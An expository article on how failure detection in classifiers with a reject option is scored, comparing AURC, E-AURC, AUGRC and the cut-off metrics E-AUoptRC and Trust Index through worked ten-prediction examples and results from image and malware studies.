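# Does judging failure detection on only part of the confidence range mislead about a classifier's reliability?

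## Rejecting uncertain predictions and the risk-coverage curve

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a cell from a smear test as normal or abnormal. A basic classifier always gives an answer, even when the image is blurred or the cell looks like nothing in the training data. A reject option lets the system withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. Researchers have worked on this since at least 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons for using it: accuracy rises on the remaining predictions, users trust a system that makes fewer mistakes, and people need to step in for only a few cases. The paper distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right label (for example, because two classes overlap), from rejection for novelty, where the input is too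 unlike the training data. The metrics below count all wrong answers equally, whatever their cause.

When a classifier rejects an input, the case usually goes to a human expert or a more powerful model, or more data is collected (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*). A diagnostic model can pass an unclear tumour to a radiologist, and a lender's model can pass a borderline application to an analyst. In cervical screening, where the great majority of slides are negative, Albzour and Lam (2026, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*) describe a classifier that clears the slides it classifies with high confidence and refers the rest to a specialist. The specialist can also be wrong. Learning to defer takes the expert's quality into account, which *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) treats as a main difference from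 plain rejection. The metrics below all apply to plain rejection, so they don't measure whether rejected cases are eventually decided correctly.

### Coverage, risk and ranking

Failure detection uses a confidence score, a number attached to each prediction, to tell a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. The usual score is the softmax probability, the probability that the network's last layer gives to the class it has picked. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets and found that none of the more advanced methods did consistently better than this baseline.

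A threshold turns the score into a decision: the system accepts the predictions whose confidence reaches the threshold and rejects the others. Coverage, written c, is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, and the rejection rate is 1 − c. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions:

selective risk = (accepted errors) / (accepted predictions)

At full coverage nothing is rejected, and selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate, 1 − a, where a is its accuracy.

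A deployed system runs at one operating point, a threshold that determines its coverage and risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) set out three ways of choosing it. The designer can assign a loss to each rejection and minimise the total expected loss, fix the highest tolerable risk and accept as many inputs as that allows, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise the risk. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank inputs by the expected loss of predicting on them, accept those below a threshold, and decide at random for those exactly at it. For a given classifier, a confidence score therefore serves to rank the inputs, and most evaluations of failure detection measure how good that ranking is.

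The simplest measure of failure detection is the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative confidence score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The failure AUROC doesn't measure accuracy, so a classifier that is right half the time can have the same value as one that is right 99% of the time.

Ranking quality differs from calibration, which concerns whether predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with the same predictions in the same order of confidence, but made one heavily overconfident. Both had a failure AUROC of 0.82, although the calibration error was 0.45 for the overconfident model and 0.02 for the other.

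### Ten predictions, sorted by confidence

If we sort ten predictions from most to least confident and the third, eighth and tenth are wrong, the accuracy a is 0.7. A prediction's position t is its rank divided by the number of predictions, so the error at rank 3 has t = 0.3. A system with coverage c accepts the predictions with t up to c. Each step down the list lowers the confidence threshold just enough to accept one more prediction.

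| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Selective risk if the ranking were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 7 | right | 0.7 | 1 | 1/7 | 0 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 2 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
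| 9 | right | 0.9 | 2 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here it jumps to 1/3 at the error at rank 3, falls to 1/7 after four correct predictions, and then rises to 3/10 at full coverage. The error at rank 3 is a high-confidence error, meaning a wrong prediction near the top of the ranking. Although it is only one of the three errors, it produces the curve's highest point. The left-hand part of the curve, where the system accepts only its most confident predictions, is the low-coverage region.

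With thousands of predictions, the curve is usually smoother. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot one for 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred classes. The network's risk is about 0.29 on all the images and about 0.06 on the half with the highest confidence.

Geifman and his co-authors reduce the curve to a single number by averaging the selective risk over all the coverages. This is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, and lower is better. The ten risks in the table add up to 1.865, so the AURC is about 0.187. The failure AUROC uses the same ranking, but it is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one has the higher confidence. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs, and the correct one has the higher confidence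 in 15 of them, so the failure AUROC is 15/21, or about 0.714.

Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected selective risk of a system whose target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. It therefore gives accepting 5% of inputs the same weight as accepting 95%. Hardly anyone would choose an operating point at random, and the case for scoring only part of the curve begins with this objection.

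Two conventions affect the AURC value. Tied scores have no order, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. Albzour and Lam join the points with straight lines, integrate from a coverage of 1/n (where n is the number of predictions) to 1, and divide by the width of that range. They say this gives slightly larger values than integrating without the division. On a small test set, AURC values from two papers may differ for this reason alone.

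### The perfect ranking and the optimal point

Part of the 0.187 comes from the classifier's error rate rather than its ranking. A classifier that makes many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence score perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of molecule identification. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC that the best possible ranking would give the same classifier.

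The best possible ranking puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. With n predictions, an of them are correct. As long as coverage is at or below a, the system accepts cn predictions, there are enough correct ones to fill the quota, and the risk is zero. Beyond that point the correct predictions have run out. The system accepts all an of them, and the remaining (c − a)n are errors, so

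risk of the perfect ranking = 0 for c ≤ a, and (c − a)/c for c > a.

In the example, a is 0.7, and the formula gives 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, 0.2/0.9 = 2/9 and 3/10, as in the last column of the table. The curve rises most steeply just past a and flattens towards full coverage.

The optimal point is the coverage c = a, where this curve starts to rise from zero. At that coverage, a perfect ranking would have rejected every error and no correct predictions. For the CIFAR-100 network, this coverage is 0.71.

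The area under the perfect curve follows by integrating (c − a)/c, which is 1 − a/c, from a to 1:

perfect AURC = (1 − a) + a ln a

For a = 0.7, the integral is 0.050. The exact sum over the ten predictions is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10, or about 0.065. The two differ because the integral treats the curve as continuous, which is inaccurate with only ten points. On the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, Geifman and colleagues found almost no difference, with 0.04802 for the sum and 0.04800 for the integral.

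The excess AURC, or E-AURC, is the AURC minus the perfect AURC. This is the area between the two curves, which in the example is 0.187 − 0.065, or about 0.122. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the gap at each coverage as the distance between the real curve and the perfect one, and note that adding up these gaps over all coverages gives the E-AURC.

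The subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Suppose the confidence score is pure noise for a classifier with accuracy a. Then the expected risk is 1 − a at every coverage, so the AURC is also 1 − a, and the E-AURC is −a ln a. That is about 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, although the confidence scores are equally uninformative. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize E-AURC for the same reason in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, citing earlier demonstrations. They propose a different area, AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs rather than by accepted inputs alone.

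The perfect ranking is also a benchmark that one can compute only after the true labels are known. Rabanser and Papernot give several reasons why real systems fall short of it. Some inputs are inherently ambiguous, so no score could identify in advance which of them the classifier will get wrong. Models also have limited capacity, and scores rank some errors above some correct answers. So a risk above zero at the optimal point does not by itself show that the score is poor.

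People most often confuse ranking with calibration here. Calibration alone does not guarantee zero risk up to the optimal point, although Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, write that "a perfectly calibrated model" would have none. A model that gives every input a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its expected risk is 0.3 at every coverage because its scores don't rank the inputs.

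### Two meanings of "the high-confidence region"

Judging failure detection "only in the high-confidence region" can mean two nearly opposite things. It can mean scoring coverages from 0 to a, where the system accepts only confident predictions and rejects a large share of its inputs, or scoring coverages from a to 1, where the system rejects few inputs and always accepts the confident majority. Both versions restrict the thresholds rather than the predictions. The error at rank 3 is still among the accepted predictions at coverages of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so a score that starts at a still counts it.

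The choice can determine which of two models looks better. Another classifier also makes three errors in ten predictions, but at ranks 6, 7 and 8.

| | Errors at ranks 3, 8, 10 | Errors at ranks 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Contribution to AURC from coverages 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.109 | 0.045 |
| Contribution to AURC from coverages 0.8 to 1 | 0.077 | 0.101 |
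| AURC (parts may not add up exactly, because of rounding) | 0.187 | 0.146 |

The two rankings have the same accuracy and failure AUROC. The ranking with errors at 6, 7 and 8 is clearly better on coverages up to a, since it makes no mistake in its first five predictions. It is worse on coverages above a, since by rank 8 it has made all three of its errors and the ranking with errors at 3, 8 and 10 has made only two. Over the whole curve, the ranking with errors at 6, 7 and 8 has the better AURC. A hospital that wants to automate the surest half of its cases should prefer that ranking (a risk of 0 against 1/5), while one that can send back two cases in ten should prefer the other (2/8 against 3/8).

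Papers do not always state which coverage range they used. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the claim that a yes-or-no flag on a language model's chain of reasoning indicates reliability better than other signals that take little compute. The original paper gave an area under the risk-coverage curve without its range, but one clue in its table was consistent with an area that stopped at 73.7% coverage, the share of reasoning chains that the flag accepts (221 of 300). The reproduction computed both the truncated area and the full one. The general claim failed with either, but in one setting, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, the claim held only with the truncated area.

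That truncated area covers the low coverages, but the debate about partial evaluation is mainly about the range from a to 1. Ao and colleagues propose evaluating only this range, arguing that a deployed system is unlikely to discard more than half of its data. They measure performance there with an area called E-AUoptRC and with the accuracy at the optimal point, which they call the Trust Index. Traub and colleagues want whole-range metrics for comparing methods in general, but they also accept a partial area for an application in which some coverages are known to be irrelevant. It is hard to know which coverages those are, and the optimal point doesn't identify them, because it depends on the classifier's accuracy rather than on how many cases a hospital or lender can send back.

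## How the area under the whole curve weights each error

The AURC is a sum of contributions from each wrong prediction, and each contribution depends only on the prediction's position in the confidence ranking. The choice of which coverages to score therefore determines how much an error counts at each position. Over the whole curve, an error near the top of the ranking counts many times more than one near the bottom, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

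### The weight of a single error

Take one error at position t in a ranking of n predictions. The system accepts it at every coverage c from t upwards. At coverage c it accepts cn predictions in total, so this one error adds 1/(cn) to the selective risk. Averaging over all coverages gives

contribution to AURC = (1/n) × (integral of 1/c from t to 1) = (−ln t)/n

The weight of an error at position t is therefore −ln t. That is 4.61 at t = 0.01, 0.69 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.9, so one error at t = 0.01 weighs as much as about 44 errors at t = 0.9.

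On a finite test set, a sum replaces the integral, and an error at rank k has weight 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n. In the ten-prediction example with errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10, the weights are 1.429, 0.336 and 0.100. Their total is 1.865, which equals the sum of the ten selective risks. The error at rank 3 contributes 77% of that total.

The weight averages 1 over all positions. It is above 1 for t below 1/e (about 0.37) and below 1 for the rest of the ranking. The most confident fraction s of predictions has a share s(1 − ln s) of the total weight, so the most confident tenth has 33% and the most confident half has 85%. The least confident tenth, where a good confidence score puts many of the errors, has about 0.5%.

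The weights of neighbouring ranks k and k+1 differ by 1/k, so swapping an error at rank 10 with a correct prediction just below it improves the AURC 100 times as much as the same swap at rank 1,000.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for the whole population of inputs, rather than for one test set, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. They write the AURC as the expected value of a prediction's loss multiplied by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that prediction's. Since 1 − G is the position t, −ln(1 − G) is the weight derived above. The researchers describe the AURC as a redistribution of the classifier's ordinary risk because the weights average 1. A useful confidence score lowers the AURC by moving errors to positions with small weights.

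The largest weights are also the hardest to estimate. A test set shows that a prediction ranks first among n, but not exactly what share of all possible inputs would rank above it. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the weight of the top-ranked prediction has a standard error of about 1.3 even in a very large test set, compared with about 0.03 for a prediction in the middle of a set of 1,000. The AURC as a whole still converges to its population value at a rate of √(ln n / n), only slightly slower than an ordinary average. But when two models differ in a few top-ranked errors, comparing them depends on the weights that are estimated least precisely.

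### Drawing the coverage at random

The logarithm comes from averaging selective risk evenly over coverage, which is the uniform random draw that Franc and colleagues describe. No deployment draws its coverage that way: a screening laboratory, for example, won't find 3% and 93% equally likely. To see how much this matters, replace the uniform draw with any other distribution, with density h(c). The same derivation then gives

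weight of an error at t = integral of h(c)/c from t to 1

With h(c) = 1 this is −ln t again. If the system always runs at one coverage c₀, every accepted error has weight 1/c₀, whatever its rank, and every rejected error has none. The weight rises steeply towards t = 0 only because the average includes very low coverages. For example, an error at t = 0.01 has a weight of 4.61, half of which comes from coverages below 10%. Cutting the curve at the optimal point leaves out the low coverages and so limits the weight.

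Drawing the coverage uniformly can be defended, because a researcher who publishes a new confidence score doesn't know who will use it or at what coverage. Traub and colleagues liken whole-range metrics to the AUROC in ordinary binary classification, which describes a classifier in general, whereas sensitivity at a fixed specificity describes it at one setting. Not knowing the coverage is a good reason to average over many coverages, but a much weaker reason to give the range from 0 to 10% the same weight as the range from 80% to 90%.

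### AUGRC and its linear weights

Traub and colleagues accept averaging over all coverages but object to what the AURC averages. Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system has already accepted the prediction. That is a useful number for a patient whose result the system has just accepted. For a comparison of whole systems, they argue, one wants the probability that an incoming case is both wrong and accepted, because nobody knows yet which cases the system will reject. They call this the generalized risk:

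generalized risk = (accepted errors) / (all inputs) = c × selective risk

The AUGRC is the area under this quantity plotted against coverage. An error at position t now adds 1/n at every coverage from t to 1, regardless of how many predictions are accepted, so its weight is 1 − t. These weights average ½ rather than 1, so the table doubles them to make the two columns comparable.

| | AURC | AUGRC, doubled |
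|---|---|---|
| Weight at t = 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| Weight at t = 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Weight at t = 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Weight at t = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Share of weight on the most confident 1% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Share of weight on the most confident 10% | 33% | 19% |
| Share of weight on the least confident 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Both metrics give a confident error more weight than a hesitant one. The weights differ most in the top few per cent of the confidence ranking, where the logarithmic weight grows without limit while the linear weight stays bounded.

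With linear weights, every exchange of neighbouring predictions is worth the same, 1/n², wherever in the ranking it takes place. The failure AUROC has this property too, and the AUGRC is a simple function of it and of accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term is the penalty for ranking errors above correct predictions, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. A random confidence score gives an AUGRC of ½(1 − a). Subtracting the perfect AUGRC and dividing by a(1 − a) leaves one minus the failure AUROC. AUGRC therefore separates accuracy from ranking cleanly, which E-AURC does not.

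The AUGRC is also the rate of undetected errors among all inputs, averaged over coverages. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the best methods in the paper have an AUGRC of about 0.0041, or roughly four accepted errors per thousand images on average. Traub and colleagues also interpret the AUGRC as the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are either both wrong, or one wrong and one right with the wrong one more confident. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC. For a classifier that is always wrong, for example, the probability is 1 and the AUGRC is ½. The AUGRC equals the probability that the first of two random predictions is wrong and has higher confidence than the second.

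The AUGRC also averages over a uniform draw of coverage, so the objection that no one deploys a system this way applies to it too. One can equally read it as an average of selective risk in which high coverages count more. With the density h(c) = 2c, the weight formula gives 2(1 − t), which is the weight in the doubled AUGRC. Coverage then falls below 10% with probability 1%, compared with 10% under the uniform draw. This density is probably more realistic for a system meant to handle most of its inputs, but it is still a guess.

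Franc and colleagues had earlier proposed the SELE loss as a stand-in for the AURC that is easier to optimise. It has the same formula as the AUGRC when no scores are tied. They state that the AURC always lies between one and two times this loss, but Zhou and colleagues disprove the upper limit with an example of five predictions in which only the most confident is wrong. That error has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, in the AURC and 1 in the SELE loss. In a large test set, the AURC weight, −ln t, is more than twice the SELE weight, 1 − t, for every error in roughly the top fifth of the ranking.

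The two weightings can give almost the same result when used as training objectives. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with each and then measured the AURC. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had an AURC of 0.0447 with either weighting, compared with 0.0497 with the standard cross-entropy loss.

### Whether AURC is inconsistent

Traub and colleagues require that a metric improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same. AURC fails this test in their toy example of 20 predictions because one confidence score has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than another but a better AURC.

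A similar conflict appears with ten predictions. Moving the three errors from ranks 3, 8 and 10 to ranks 5, 7 and 8 lowers the failure AUROC from 0.714 to 0.667 and raises the AUGRC from 0.12 to 0.13, so both get worse. But the AURC improves from 0.187 to 0.166, because the first error now comes two places later.

This is weaker evidence against AURC than it looks, because the test defines ranking quality by failure AUROC. Moving a single error down past a correct prediction always lowers the AURC, and so does replacing an error with a correct prediction at the same position. For a fixed number of errors, AURC and failure AUROC can disagree only when some errors have moved down and others up, and then someone has to decide how much each move should count. Failure AUROC counts every one-place move equally. That's a reasonable convention, but it would not suit a hospital that automates only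 the cases its classifier is most confident about. Such a hospital should prefer a ranking with errors at positions 6, 7 and 8 to one with errors at 3, 8 and 10, but the AUGRC is 0.12 for both.

Both areas also work when errors differ in severity, which the failure AUROC can't handle. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four scans whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the confidence ranking does more harm than swapping the last two, but a rank correlation changes equally in both cases. Under the weights above, the first swap raises AUGRC 20 times as much as the second does, and AURC 60 times as much.

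### How often the choice changes the winner

To test whether the weighting matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence-scoring methods by AURC and by AUGRC on six image datasets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They ranked the methods on 500 bootstrap samples from each test set and averaged the ranks. The three best methods differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the six datasets. Pairwise significance tests showed that the rankings were mostly stable across samples, so the random choice of test images is unlikely to explain the differences.

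Some of the change, however, comes from tuning. For that comparison they also tuned the methods separately for each metric, choosing whether to train with dropout and how to set one training parameter. In their appendix, which ranks the methods on the original test sets with the same settings for both metrics, the set of top three methods changes on only two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (the house numbers). The gaps between methods can also be tiny. On SVHN, the four best methods have AUGRC values between 0.00338 and 0.00341, a difference of three accepted errors per 100,000 images.

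The clearest reversal is on CIFAR-10, between two confidence scores. One comes from Deep Gamblers, a training method in which the network learns to abstain from uncertain predictions. The other is the entropy of predictions averaged over several passes with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The Deep Gamblers model has higher accuracy and failure AUROC, but the dropout model has the better AURC. Deep Gamblers ranks eighth of the 13 methods by AURC and third by AUGRC, while dropout entropy ranks fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

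A handful of images cause this. The Deep Gamblers model makes 446 errors on the test set, and four of them rank so high in confidence that each produces a visible peak in the risk-coverage curve at coverages up to about 0.27. Traub and colleagues looked at both models' most confident errors and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. If the label is wrong, the model's prediction may well have been correct, but the AURC still counts it as an error and penalises it most heavily because its confidence is high.

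By a rough calculation, a classifier with 95% accuracy that ranks its predictions perfectly on 10,000 images has an AURC of about 0.0013. If bad labels cause ten correct predictions at random positions to count as errors, the AURC rises by about 0.001 on average, or nearly 80% of its original value. The AUGRC is less affected because its weights are linear, but it still rises by about 40%.

Label noise can be partly fixed, though. Because so few images determine the AURC, an evaluator can check the 20 most confident errors, correct any wrong labels and recompute it. If the reversal disappears, the problem was in the dataset. If it remains, the model is wrong where its confidence is highest, and an evaluation should show that.

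### Confident errors in malware detection

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) considered using AUGRC as a main metric in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* but decided against it. Their evaluation framework, AURORA, tests classifiers that separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones. Because new malware keeps appearing, the classifiers receive fresh labels every month and have to classify apps unlike those they were trained on. The main comparison covers 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score over 30 months, with five training runs each.

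They use E-AURC to emphasise high-confidence errors. These errors stay among the accepted predictions even as the system rejects more of the uncertain ones, so no analyst ever sees them. AUGRC gives less weight to selective risk at low coverage, the region they are interested in.

Their results include such failures. DRMD, the classifier with the best detection performance (an F1 score of 43.5%), has a selective risk of 13.0% on the 1% of apps it is most confident about, compared with about 8.1% under random rejection. Its risk falls to 5.5% at 10% coverage. CADE, a method that measures how far an app lies from the centre of its class, has a risk of 16.8% at 1% coverage and stays above the random level until about 35% coverage. Ranking the same predictions by softmax probability gives a risk of 9.5% at 1% coverage. DRMD's generalized risk at 1% coverage is only 0.13% of all apps, so it adds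 very little to the AUGRC.

But those figures rest on few apps. Between 1,700 and 5,600 apps arrive each month, so 1% coverage includes 17 to 56 of them, and a risk of 13% means two to seven errors. The label problem applies here too, because the labels come from antivirus scanners. Herzog and colleagues note that such labels can change over time, although they exclude apps that only one scanner flagged.

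The argument from surviving errors also justifies only part of the weight that AURC gives to high-confidence errors. An error at position t survives at every coverage from t to 1, which is a share 1 − t of all coverages and equals the error's weight in AUGRC. An error at t = 0.01 survives at 99% of coverages and one at t = 0.5 at 50%, so AUGRC weights the first about twice as heavily as the second, while AURC weights it 6.6 times as heavily. The additional weight arises because AURC divides by the number of accepted predictions, which is justified only if an error does more harm when the system has accepted few other predictions.

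In the malware study, choosing between AUGRC and E-AURC made little difference to the overall ranking. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical orders). If that figure covers all 16 combinations, a typical one moves by about two places. The correlation is similar in the image benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, at about 0.87 for the published ranks under the same settings, even though the verdict on Deep Gamblers reverses there. The two metrics mostly separate good methods from bad ones in the same way, but they may rank different methods first, and papers usually recommend the top-ranked method.

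### Choosing between the two weightings

The choice between the AURC and the AUGRC depends mainly on whether harm grows with the share of accepted results that are wrong or with their total number. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 slides, and 5% of the accepted automatic results are wrong at both 10% and 90% coverage. That is 50 wrong results at 10% coverage and 450 at 90%. Both points add the same amount to the AURC, but the second adds nine times as much to the AUGRC. The AUGRC is more appropriate for a health authority that has to answer for every missed case. A doctor looking at one accepted result needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is 5% at either coverage.

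How much weight the most confident errors should get also depends on which coverages users might choose. AURC is sensitive to these errors, as a metric should be if users may accept only the surest few per cent of cases. If they will always accept at least half, much of the weight AURC gives these errors comes from coverages nobody will use. In their own deployment simulation, Herzog and colleagues aim to refer 400 apps a month to analysts, on average 11.7% of arrivals. At the resulting coverage of about 88%, an error in the top 1% of the ranking does no more damage than any other accepted error.

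The image benchmark compares the two rankings, which can show that the choice of area matters but not which area is right. A better test would collect the coverages at which people run such systems, count each method's accepted errors at those coverages, and check which area better predicts how the methods rank. If the coverages lie in a narrow band, an area limited to that band, such as a partial AUGRC, would probably predict that ranking better than either full area.

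## Cutting the curve at the optimal point

Ao and colleagues score the range of coverages from the optimal point to full coverage, which depends on the classifier's accuracy. For a classifier with 84% accuracy, this range includes only the thresholds at which the system rejects at most 16% of its inputs.

They have safety-critical systems in mind, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. They argue that users are unlikely to discard more than half of their data, and that a perfectly calibrated model would make no mistakes below the optimal point, so the predictions accepted there are already highly trusted. They think it is more important to compare models where errors occur. They also want a common basis for comparing models of different accuracy, since users choose different rejection rates.

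### E-AUoptRC and the Trust Index

The first of their two metrics is E-AUoptRC, the excess area under the optimal risk-coverage curve. It is the part of the E-AURC that lies between the optimal point and full coverage:

E-AUoptRC = integral from a to 1 of [selective risk at c − (c − a)/c]

The subtracted term is the risk of a perfect ranking at the same coverage. Lower values are better, and a perfect ranking scores 0. The second metric, the Trust Index or TI, is the accuracy on the accepted predictions at the optimal point:

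TI = 1 − selective risk at c = a

In the ten-prediction example with errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10, the system accepts one error among seven predictions at the optimal point, so the Trust Index is 6/7, or about 0.857. Above that point, the risk exceeds that of a perfect ranking only at a coverage of 0.8 (2/8 against 1/8), which gives an E-AUoptRC of 0.0125. With errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8, the Trust Index is 0.714 and the E-AUoptRC is about 0.036. The ranking with errors at 3, 8 and 10 therefore scores better on both metrics, but worse on the AURC.

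Ao and colleagues write that the Trust Index (TI) mimics E-AUoptRC and is easier to compute, and simple geometry explains the resemblance. The excess risk is 1 − TI at the optimal point and 0 at full coverage, where every ranking accepts all predictions. If it fell in a straight line between them, the area would be a triangle of ½(1 − a)(1 − TI), where a is the classifier's accuracy. Their example model, a Swin Transformer, has an accuracy of 84.39% and a Trust Index of 0.901 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The triangle's area is therefore 0.0077, compared with the 0.0065 they report for E-AUoptRC.

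### What the cut does to each error

Ao and colleagues don't calculate how much each error counts, but the weights follow from the definition. The scored coverages now start at a, so an error at position t adds to the risk from t or from a, whichever is larger, up to full coverage:

weight of an error = −ln a for t ≤ a, and −ln t for t > a

The weight never exceeds −ln a, which is 0.17 for an accuracy of 0.84. The table compares this cut with one at half coverage and one for a classifier with 95% accuracy.

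| Position of the error | Whole curve | Coverages from 0.5 | Coverages from 0.84 | Coverages from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| t = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With a cut at 0.84, an error among the most confident 1% of predictions counts exactly as much as one at t = 0.8. Reordering the most confident 84% of predictions in any way changes neither the E-AUoptRC nor the Trust Index. AUGRC, by comparison, gives an error at t = 0.01 about five times the weight of one at t = 0.8.

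The flat weight has an advantage when labels are wrong. In the earlier calculation for a classifier with 95% accuracy, ten mislabelled images out of 10,000 raised the AURC by about 0.001. With a cut at 0.95, each has a weight of at most 0.05, so together they add no more than about 0.00005 to the area under the curve. The four very confident errors that spoiled the Deep Gamblers model's AURC would also have almost no extra influence.

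### Rejected correct answers and missed failures

E-AUoptRC also has an interpretation that the word "risk" hides. At coverage c, the accepted errors make up c × (selective risk) of all inputs. A perfect ranking would accept c − a. Every error accepted beyond that number has taken the place of a correct prediction, which the system has rejected. So for coverages from a upwards,

c × (excess risk) = share of all inputs that the classifier got right but the system rejected

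In the ten-prediction example, the excess risk at a coverage of 0.8 is 1/8. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, or one prediction in ten. This is the correct prediction at rank 9, which the system rejects along with the error at rank 10.

Below the optimal point, the perfect ranking has no risk, so c × (excess risk) is the share of all inputs that are accepted errors. The E-AURC measures these accepted errors below the optimal point and needless rejections above it, while E-AUoptRC measures only the needless rejections. If two models have the same accuracy and coverage, this difference doesn't affect which one scores better, because the model with fewer accepted errors also has fewer needless rejections. It does change what the number means, and a laboratory manager could take E-AUoptRC as a measure of wasted specialist time.

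At the optimal point, the system accepts as many predictions as there are correct ones, so the number of wrong predictions it accepts equals the number of correct predictions it rejects. The Trust Index is therefore both the precision (the share of accepted predictions that are correct) and the recall (the share of correct predictions that the system accepts).

The share of the classifier's failures that the system catches there is

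share of errors caught = 1 − a(1 − TI)/(1 − a)

The Swin model misclassifies 15.6% of all inputs, and accepted errors make up 0.844 × 0.099, or 8.4%, of all inputs. The system therefore catches about 46% of the errors, while a random ranking would catch about 16%. Since it rejects as many inputs as there are errors, about 46% of the rejected predictions are wrong, and more than half of the cases it would send to an expert were already classified correctly.

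A Trust Index of 0.901 looks much more reassuring than a failure detector that misses more than half the failures, but both describe the same result. Small differences in the index also correspond to large differences in the share of failures caught. Ao and colleagues report 0.901 for the Swin model in their results, but when they discuss its curve they give a Trust Index of 0.92, with a risk of approximately 0.08 at the optimal point. At 0.92, the detector would catch about 57% of failures rather than less than half.

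They describe the Trust Index as combining performance and calibration, but it depends only on accuracy and the order of the predictions. The two models that Bernhardt and colleagues simulated, which differ only in calibration, would have the same Trust Index, so calibration has to be measured separately. Recalibrating a model can change the index only by reordering its predictions, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that recalibration which only rescales the scores rarely reorders them. They found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before the softmax, improved calibration but not ranking. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved both.

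### Two classifiers that the cut cannot tell apart

An invented example shows how much the flat weight can hide. Two classifiers each make 100 predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and get 20 wrong. Both have 12 errors at ranks 89 to 100, where a good confidence score should put them. The first classifier's other eight errors are its most confident predictions, at ranks 1 to 8, while the second's are at ranks 73 to 80.

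| | Errors at 1–8 and 89–100 | Errors at 73–80 and 89–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trust Index | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E-AUoptRC | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 16% | 0% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| AUGRC | 0.085 | 0.027 |
| AURC | 0.286 | 0.030 |

The optimal point is a coverage of 80%. Both systems have accepted eight errors by that point, and after that they make the same mistakes at the same coverages. The two cut metrics are therefore equal, while the AURC differs by a factor of more than nine.

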